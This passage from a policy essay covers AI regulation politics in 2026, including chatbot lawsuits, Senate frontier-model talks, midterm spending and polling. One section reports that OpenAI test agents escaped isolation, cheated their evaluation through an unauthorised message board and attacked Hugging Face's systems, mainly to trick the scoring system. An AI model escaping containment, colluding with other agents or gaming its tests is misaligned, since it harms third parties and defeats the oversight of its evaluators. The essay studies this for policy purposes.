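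Canadians, however, have turned to American courts. The Tumbler Ridge families sued in California, and so did Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reported that Carrier wants the court to order independent audits and "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm. British Columbia's government has hired lawyers in California as well as at home, according to CJDC-TV's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. The EU is moving toward the American position through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, defines software as a product and covers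 medically recognised psychological harm. The EU adopted it in 2024, before the chatbot cases had much influence in Europe.

Speech law in these places differs less from that of the United States than the lack of a First Amendment suggests. MediaPolicy.ca expects a challenge to Canada's age limit under the constitutional guarantee of free expression, and notes that a French court blocked a similar ban in August 2026.

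Rivalry between levels of government had a different effect in Canada than in the United States. British Columbia threatened to legislate to get a stronger national law, whereas American states were defending their laws against federal preemption. Canada had no preemption bill for child-safety groups and people worried about catastrophe to oppose together, and they have not formed anything like the American alliance of 2025.

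The European bargain also delayed protection from biased systems for job applicants and borrowers, whom the present-harms camp had been defending since before ChatGPT. The frontier duties, already in force, survived. In Congress, by contrast, the offers that protected children tended to leave state frontier laws unprotected.

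## The Hugging Face break-in, the Senate talks and the 2026 elections

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but the break-in was a small version of what the catastrophic-risk camp had long warned about. It is a useful comparison with the suicides because, if a teenager's death leads to rules about chatbots, a publicized loss of control should lead to rules about powerful models. The break-in did lead to proposals for such rules in Congress, but none had become law by early December.

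### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some got out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI then let two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, study about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored and trick the scoring system. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The findings point to models that, without being hostile,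 pursued a narrow goal and ignored the limits on how they could reach it.

The investigation covered only one week, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and the full extent of the damage. METR and Redwood took no payment.

They also found that an unreleased internal model did most of the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for roughly 5 percent. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would therefore have applied too late. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that most AI regulation doesn't cover what companies do with models internally.

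After the suicides, bereaved families advocated for chatbot bills, and their loss gave them a personal claim on legislators' attention. The victim of the break-in, Hugging Face, was a technology company that wanted fewer restrictions on AI models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that American models had refused to help analyse the attack because defensive work looked too much like hacking. The company had used a Chinese open model instead, and Delangue wanted more unrestricted models of that kind. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI asked for new regulation.

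### The first bills

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to do so (The Next Web, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Six House members from both parties proposed a second bill that would have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the most powerful models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

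Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million in computing resources to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to an article his office reproduced in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*.

Lieu and Moran had probably started work before the disclosure, because two days is a very short time to write such a bill. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when California's SB 1047 proposed requiring a way to shut models down.

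### Other news that frightened Congress

The break-in came in the middle of a year of alarming news about AI, and several later events are more likely to have prompted particular responses. The table lists the main events and the responses that reporters or officials linked to them.

| 2026 | Event | Linked response |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic introduces Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities | Executive order in June on voluntary government testing; two weeks of export controls on Anthropic models |
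| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in | Kill Switch Act; House audit bill; calls for an investigation |
| Late August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | Letters to OpenAI from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | Faster Senate talks |
| September | Companies disclose more intrusions by their agents | Voluntary slowdowns and an accord with the White House |

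Mythos had already changed the Trump administration's approach before the break-in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, thought the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own but would add to what Mythos had shown. His view resembles one in political science that accumulated experience opens policy windows more often than a single event does.

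Coxon's resignation complicates the comparison with the suicides. Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), the warning startled lawmakers into paying attention. Coxon was not a victim, but was still an identifiable person with a story that was easy to repeat, whereas the break-in had involved about 700 agents and a technical investigation. Catastrophic risk, too, may need to be tied to an identifiable person to hold legislators' attention, though one case is weak evidence for that.

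Sources close to the Senate negotiations told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The resignation can't be the whole explanation, because the Commerce Committee was already planning to consider a frontier bill more than a month earlier. It probably gave senators a reason to hurry.

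### What the senators were negotiating

The talks involved Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, was now discussing whether the federal government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

The senators published no text, so this account of the terms comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. Under the draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. According to *US Senators Mull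 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

This proposal was much stronger than SB 53, and closer to the ban on unsafe releases that was dropped from New York's RAISE Act. It still would not have limited computing power. Authority over releases would not by itself have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the main model. A duty of care might have helped if it covered testing, since someone could then have asked whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

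The hardest dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans wanted industry to have a large part in setting any standard. A company that tests its own model knows it best, but also decides what counts as a failure. OpenAI's experience in July weakened the case for leaving testing to the developer. Government testers would be more independent, but they would need staff and computing resources to keep up with several laboratories at once.

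Cruz said he aimed to deal with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. After the break-in, which involved neither, many people feared a wider range of harms. A bill limited to those threats might have done little about agents that attack computer systems.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the negotiations and made her concerns public on 9 September. She opposed a light-touch law and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. On the Senate floor the following week, she asked for "independent testing and real safeguards", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

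Anthropic raised objections too. Punchbowl News reported that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the laboratory that had supported SB 53 and warned most loudly about catastrophe resisted a power that could have stopped it from acting.

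### How the talks stalled

Republican leaders were doubtful from the start. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Two weeks later, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that the committee could now take up a bill only after the election, in the final weeks of the old Congress.

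Other proposals fared no better. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some meant to help the industry grow. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had his own kill-switch bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, including one to create an AI Safety Board, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate usually requires unanimous consent, so one objection can stop it, and the blocked attempts don't show how many senators would have voted no.

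Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, planned the only bill that would clearly have limited AI development itself. It would have banned work on superintelligence and paused AI development more broadly. Johnson rejected any moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China.

On 29 September, the day Semafor reported the standstill, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These promises resemble the requirements of several bills but aren't legally binding. The talks had already stalled, so the accord can't have caused the standstill, but it gave Republicans who preferred self-regulation an example to cite afterwards.

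Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. No legislature had required either step. By December OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Four customers responded to the talk of a slowdown with an antitrust suit, alleging that the laboratories had illegally coordinated it.

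In October Cantwell issued a framework of her own, a rival starting point to the draft she had criticised.

State officials had more freedom to act. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California sued the company over the break-in in November.

### Did child safety get in the way?

The best evidence that the two agendas competed is Cruz's explanation for cancelling a committee session on the frontier bill. Stan reports that Cruz had scheduled the session before the August recess and then cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. On 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the committee approved a package of children's bills instead.

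Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*, written just before that session, gives a less dramatic reason. It says Cruz confirmed the delay while senators were still negotiating over mandatory testing, government oversight and how companies should reduce risks. Both explanations could be true. The Kids Online Safety Act had been around since 2022 and the CHATBOT Act since April, while the frontier bill had no public text. A chair with one session left before a recess will usually take up the bills that are ready. Cruz could also defend the choice easily, since he told parents in his prepared remarks that "the horror stories are real" (Senate Commerce Committee).

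By September, the committee had dealt with the children's bills, and Coxon's resignation had made senators more anxious about advanced AI than they had been in July. The frontier bill still stalled over testing, state laws and Republican reluctance. Child safety therefore seems to have delayed the bill by a few weeks, and there is little sign that an August session would have produced an agreement that senators could not reach in September.

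A better argument that protecting children from chatbots competed with frontier regulation is that senators who had voted for the former could tell voters in November that they had acted on AI. That would fit the prediction that a narrow rule satisfies the demand for a broader one. But no senator who resisted the frontier bill is on record as giving this reason, and they had other reasons, including the president's opposition.

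There is also evidence that supporters of each agenda helped the other. On 31 July, dozens of organisations asked Congress to investigate the break-in and consider binding rules for frontier developers. The signers of Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) include consumer, civil rights and climate groups, a voice actors' association, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned for the GUARD Act. Groups concerned with present harms signed even though the letter was about runaway agents and didn't mention children. In June 2025, the Future of Life Institute had joined a letter about present harms that left out catastrophic risk.

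The exchange had limits. Common Sense Media and the best-known parents' groups did not sign the letter. The letter also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority to adopt stronger protections, which both camps already wanted, so neither had to give anything up.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the GUARD Act, worked on both subjects. In September 2025 they had introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it. Both also demanded answers from Altman about Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hawley sent 16 questions and that Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on independent investigators.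 Two years of dealing with parents had given them a low opinion of OpenAI's assurances, which probably made them quicker to investigate. But they kept the two subjects in separate bills, and only the GUARD Act had passed a committee unanimously.

California acted on both frontier AI risk and child safety within two days. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for designating independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. He signed Adam's Law the next day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had also written the vetoed chatbot bill AB 1064. Both auditing bills dated from 2025, so the break-in didn't inspire them, and nobody had to choose between them and child safety. They will take time to have any effect. According to LaCasse, the deadlines are January 2028 for the assessments and January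 2029 for the registry.

### Money and advertisements in the midterms

Two networks of political committees had been preparing for the November elections since 2025. Leading the Future wants a single, industry-friendly national standard. It raised $125 million in 2025, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws with weak federal ones. Its founders are two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Meta set up its own committees for state races and planned to spend about $65 million.

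These sums are better evidence of what companies wanted than of what voters wanted, and the early advertisements often had little to do with either camp's main worries. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration authorities. This criticism was a way to reach Democratic primary voters, who might well have liked a law on AI safety.

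Public First, which is funded by a company that warns of catastrophe, began with advertisements for two Republicans. One praised Marsha Blackburn for protecting children online, and the other praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for trying to keep advanced chips from China. Meta made children part of its message too, promising to support candidates who would put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Both sides evidently thought child safety was a politically safe subject, although they wanted different laws. They made these choices months before the break-in, so the choices don't show whether campaign consultants thought catastrophe was a losing subject afterwards.

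In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI was rarely the leading issue in a race, so the result does not show how voters judged the Senate draft or chatbots. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had told Politico that AI was consistently among his voters' top concerns, but he was also pushing for a House committee on AI.

The election result still changes who controls the bills. From January 2027 Democrats will lead the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell has been the senior Democrat and has rejected the sort of preemption the 2026 draft contained. House Democrats had begun planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

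### The four tests

The main proposals predate the break-in. Aides told Roll Call that Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill they had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was almost a year old. The incident gave these ideas a new example, much as Birkland would expect.

The negotiators never published the Senate text, so it's hard to say how it changed. The terms that leaked in September were much tougher than those of Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill, which relied largely on companies' own reports and certifications. Mythos, the break-in and Coxon's warning all came between the two versions, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them. None of the leaked terms concerned children or chatbots.

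Supporters of frontier rules often cited the break-in. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois, called it a "warning shot" in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact, a modest request given that two of the three legislators had sponsored state frontier laws.

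The coalition for federal action gained unusual members. Steve Bannon and Sanders appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary system for reviewing new models. OpenAI had earlier urged Congress to fund testing without requiring approval of models, but by September it was lobbying for mandatory national safety rules. Supporters agreed that Congress should act, but Cruz, Cantwell and Anthropic disagreed about who should test the models and whether states should keep their laws.

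## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

Most people never sign a coalition letter or testify at a hearing, so the history of bills reveals little about what the wider public thinks. Online debate is also a poor guide, since its tone can become more negative simply because new people join, as Rauchfleisch and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Polls that sample the whole population each time avoid this problem.

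A publicized harm could change how worried people are about AI, whether they want more regulation in general, which kinds of rules they prefer, and how much the issue affects their vote. One of these can change without the others. For example, someone may favour strict rules on chatbots but still vote based on food prices.

### How large a change has to be

Suppose a pollster questions a random sample of 1,000 people in June and another in October, and about half say yes each time. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample by luck. For each poll it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Luck affects both polls, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.24 points. If opinion hasn't changed at all, 95 percent of the differences will fall within 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4 points, of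 zero. A rise from 50 to 53 percent could therefore easily be luck, but a rise to 56 percent probably isn't.

The threshold is lower for larger samples and for answers further from 50 percent. For answers near 10 percent, it is about 2.6 points in polls of this size. Nearly all pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which raises the threshold, so 4.4 points is a minimum for answers near 50 percent.

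RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that voters increasingly doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI, citing Fox News polls in which the share expressing confidence fell from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in January 2026. The January poll questioned 1,005 registered voters. If the earlier sample was about as large, a three-point fall is too small to show that confidence declined. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* more sensibly calls voters' view largely consistent.

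Even when a change clears the threshold, its cause is hard to identify. News about Adam Raine reached the whole country at about the same time, so there is no comparison group that lived through the same months without it. When a surprising event happens during a survey, political scientists sometimes get around this problem by comparing people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. But the main AI polls are months or a year apart, which leaves time for many other things to change people's minds.

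### Concern about AI

The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It has barely changed since. The jump came after the launch of ChatGPT and more than a year before Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer.

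Three other pollsters each asked the same question before and after the Raines' lawsuit. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a series run with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Napolitan News (2026) asks voters whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America.

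| Question | Before the Setzer suit (October 2024) | Between the two suits | After the Raine suit (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | – | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
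| Napolitan News: bad for America | 34% (June 2023) | 28% (July 2025) | 39% (March 2026) |

No series shows a rise between polls taken before and after the Setzer suit. Gallup's and Napolitan's fell, though their earlier readings date from 2023 and the fall may have come before the suit. Three of the four series then rose by 8 to 11 points from before the Raine suit to after it, more than chance would readily explain with samples of around 1,000. Pew's did not, though its samples of 5,023 in June 2025 and 3,488 in June 2026 were large enough for a change of about 2.2 points to be statistically significant, before any allowance for weighting.

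The Raine case had one advantage in reaching the public because it involved a widely used product, ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 44 percent used ChatGPT and 3 percent used Character.AI.

Worry about jobs is a good rival explanation for the change in mood. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, a bigger change than on daily life (11 points) or education (10 points). Gallup's figure for job losses also rose, from 73 to 79 percent. If the Raine case had driven the change, one would expect answers about young people and everyday use to move more than answers about employment. Concern for the young also predated the lawsuit. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published four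 months earlier, described Americans as agreeing on AI's effects on the youngest generation.

Pew's overall figure stayed flat because large changes among younger and older adults went in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Adults under 30 are closest in age to Sewell and Adam, but they are also starting careers, so their growing concern may partly reflect worry about work. The share of them who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Parents of teenagers are mostly in the two middle age groups, and concern rose by only four points among people aged 30 to 49 and fell among those aged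 50 to 64.

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Since 2023, concern had fallen nine points among Republicans and risen five among Democrats. The change of president is a likelier cause of these shifts than a lawsuit over AI harm, which is unlikely to have reassured Republicans.

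Pew's last poll came a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show that event's effect. Polls taken in September 2026 found plenty of alarm, but most had no earlier results for comparison. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. That is a little surprising so soon after AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

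The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey covers advanced AI more directly, but the available waves are from 2021 and 2023. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, Americans were significantly more concerned in 2023 than in 2021. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 percent thought AI development was too fast and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. Both waves predate the Setzer suit, so they show only that worry about the pace of AI was common before any death linked to a chatbot became widely known in the United States.

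### Too fast, according to whom?

The most common polling question on the subject is now whether AI is moving too fast, and small differences in wording affect the answers more than any incident can be shown to have done. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, two of registered voters and three of all adults.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
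|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until their safety can be evaluated | 77% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
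| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question mentioned "powerful AI systems" and gave a reason for stopping, which was to evaluate their safety first. CBS asked about the speed of research and development and gave no reason. In the CBS poll, 12 percent chose to stop development, compared with 30 percent in Quinnipiac's.

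Polls by Pew and AP-NORC can't show whether the break-in changed public opinion about the pace of AI development. For Pew, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly in February 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64 percent for AP-NORC in September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three published answers account for practically everyone. If AP-NORC had made it easy to answer "don't know", its figure might well have been lower, so comparing the two results could hide a fall or exaggerate a rise.

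### Support for regulation in general

Support for more regulation was high before the best-known cases. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024, the month before Garcia sued, in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry. With support already that high, later incidents had limited room to raise it.

Quinnipiac's repeated question is the best test of whether the Raine case changed public opinion. The share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. This five-point rise is weak evidence because it is close to the threshold for a detectable change. The same poll also recorded the rise in worry about jobs, which may explain the increase.

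*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, bears on the effect of the break-in. The share wanting more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. In October, 74 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more. Even among people who say they love AI, 57 percent want more regulation. The rise is probably real if both samples had about 1,000 people, but the break-in may not be the cause, because the ten months between the polls also included other news, such as Mythos, a resignation from Anthropic and an election campaign.

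Individual polls give similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65 percent, including majorities in each party, said the government had done too little. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such regulation, commissioned that survey, and it began about a month after the Raines sued. Without an earlier survey using the same questions, it can't show whether the lawsuit changed public opinion.

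People can want AI regulation and still doubt that the government will do it well. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of people with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. It rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in the 2023 AIMS data that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, as were people who saw greater risks. The 2026 figures complicate that finding, because Democrats were keener on regulation than Republicans but had less confidence in the government to carry it out. Some of those Democrats were presumably thinking of the Trump administration rather than government in general.

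### Which kind of rule?

This question matters most for the choice between chatbot rules and limits on powerful models, but it has the least evidence. Most surveys ask about one proposal at a time, so people can approve of all of them.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between policies, and attached a counterargument to each main option. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. The full *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) adds that overriding state laws was the least popular of the proposals tested.

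Three months later the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Opinion may have hardened over the summer, but the question format alone could explain the difference. A voter who prefers standards to a ban may still support a ban when it is the only option, especially if told that the pause will end once there are rules.

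Support for independent checking is more consistent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent backed independent safety standards for AI companies. Navigator let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, and 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, compared with 33 percent for a new federal agency and 21 percent for the companies. The public seems closer to Amy Klobuchar than to her Republican colleagues on who should run the tests, the question that divided them in the Senate talks.

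None of these questions compares a rule on companion chatbots with one on frontier models. Navigator's list of concerns also mixes different risks, as the Utah poll on HB 286 did. The category chosen most often, which 44 percent of respondents put in their top two, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. The result therefore doesn't separate people worried about scams from people worried about extinction.

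It would be useful for pollsters to describe one chatbot rule and one frontier AI rule, tell respondents that Congress has time to pass only one this year, and ask which they prefer. They would repeat the question after the next publicized death. They would also need a second version in which both rules could pass, because voters may resent having to choose.

### How much it counts with voters

Navigator also asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, after the Raine suit, the Senate hearing and the first state chatbot laws, 7 percent included AI. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October.

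The ten-point rise between August and October is the clearest change in any of these series, because at such low percentages it is far too large to be chance. It coincided with the Senate negotiations, the calls for a slowdown and the first disclosures of further intrusions by AI agents. AI had remained near the bottom of the list after the chatbot deaths, and news about frontier systems, or politicians' arguments over that news, seems to have moved it up. But the break-in can't explain the whole rise, since most of it came well after OpenAI's disclosure in July, California enacted Adam's Law in September, and candidates were by then spending heavily on advertisements.

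At 21 percent, AI was level with crime and taxes and far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). AI seems much more pressing when a question lets people call it urgent without choosing it over other issues. In a May Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, nearly eight in ten called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026).

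Neither party had much to gain from the issue either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A senator would conclude that the public would broadly accept regulation but that failing to regulate was unlikely to lose anyone a seat. That may be part of why a few bereaved parents at a committee hearing could influence senators more than a two-thirds majority in a survey.

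### Does worry about one danger displace worry about another?

Critics have long said that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts from the harm it is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

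The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, one read about immediate risks such as bias, one read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

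The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower worry about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

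One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero. The paper's conclusion that there was no consistent evidence of distraction is reasonable. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

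These experiments tested whether attention to catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Chatbot deaths raise the reverse question of whether a vivid present harm draws attention away from catastrophe. Results from the group that read about immediate risks could help answer it. Hoes and Gilardi plot that group's ratings of existential risk but report no test of whether they fell. Their data are public, so anyone could run one. It would be imperfect, because a headline about biased software is very different from a transcript of a boy's last conversation.

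The effect may not be the same in both directions. Participants already took immediate harms seriously, so five headlines on another subject may have had little chance of reducing that worry. They found existential risk less plausible from the start, and a weakly held belief may be easier to crowd out. Researchers could test this directly by showing some participants a news story about a suicide linked to a chatbot, others an equally sad story unrelated to AI, and a third group a story about AI agents escaping a test. They would then ask everyone to divide a fixed amount of money or legislative time between kinds of AI risk.

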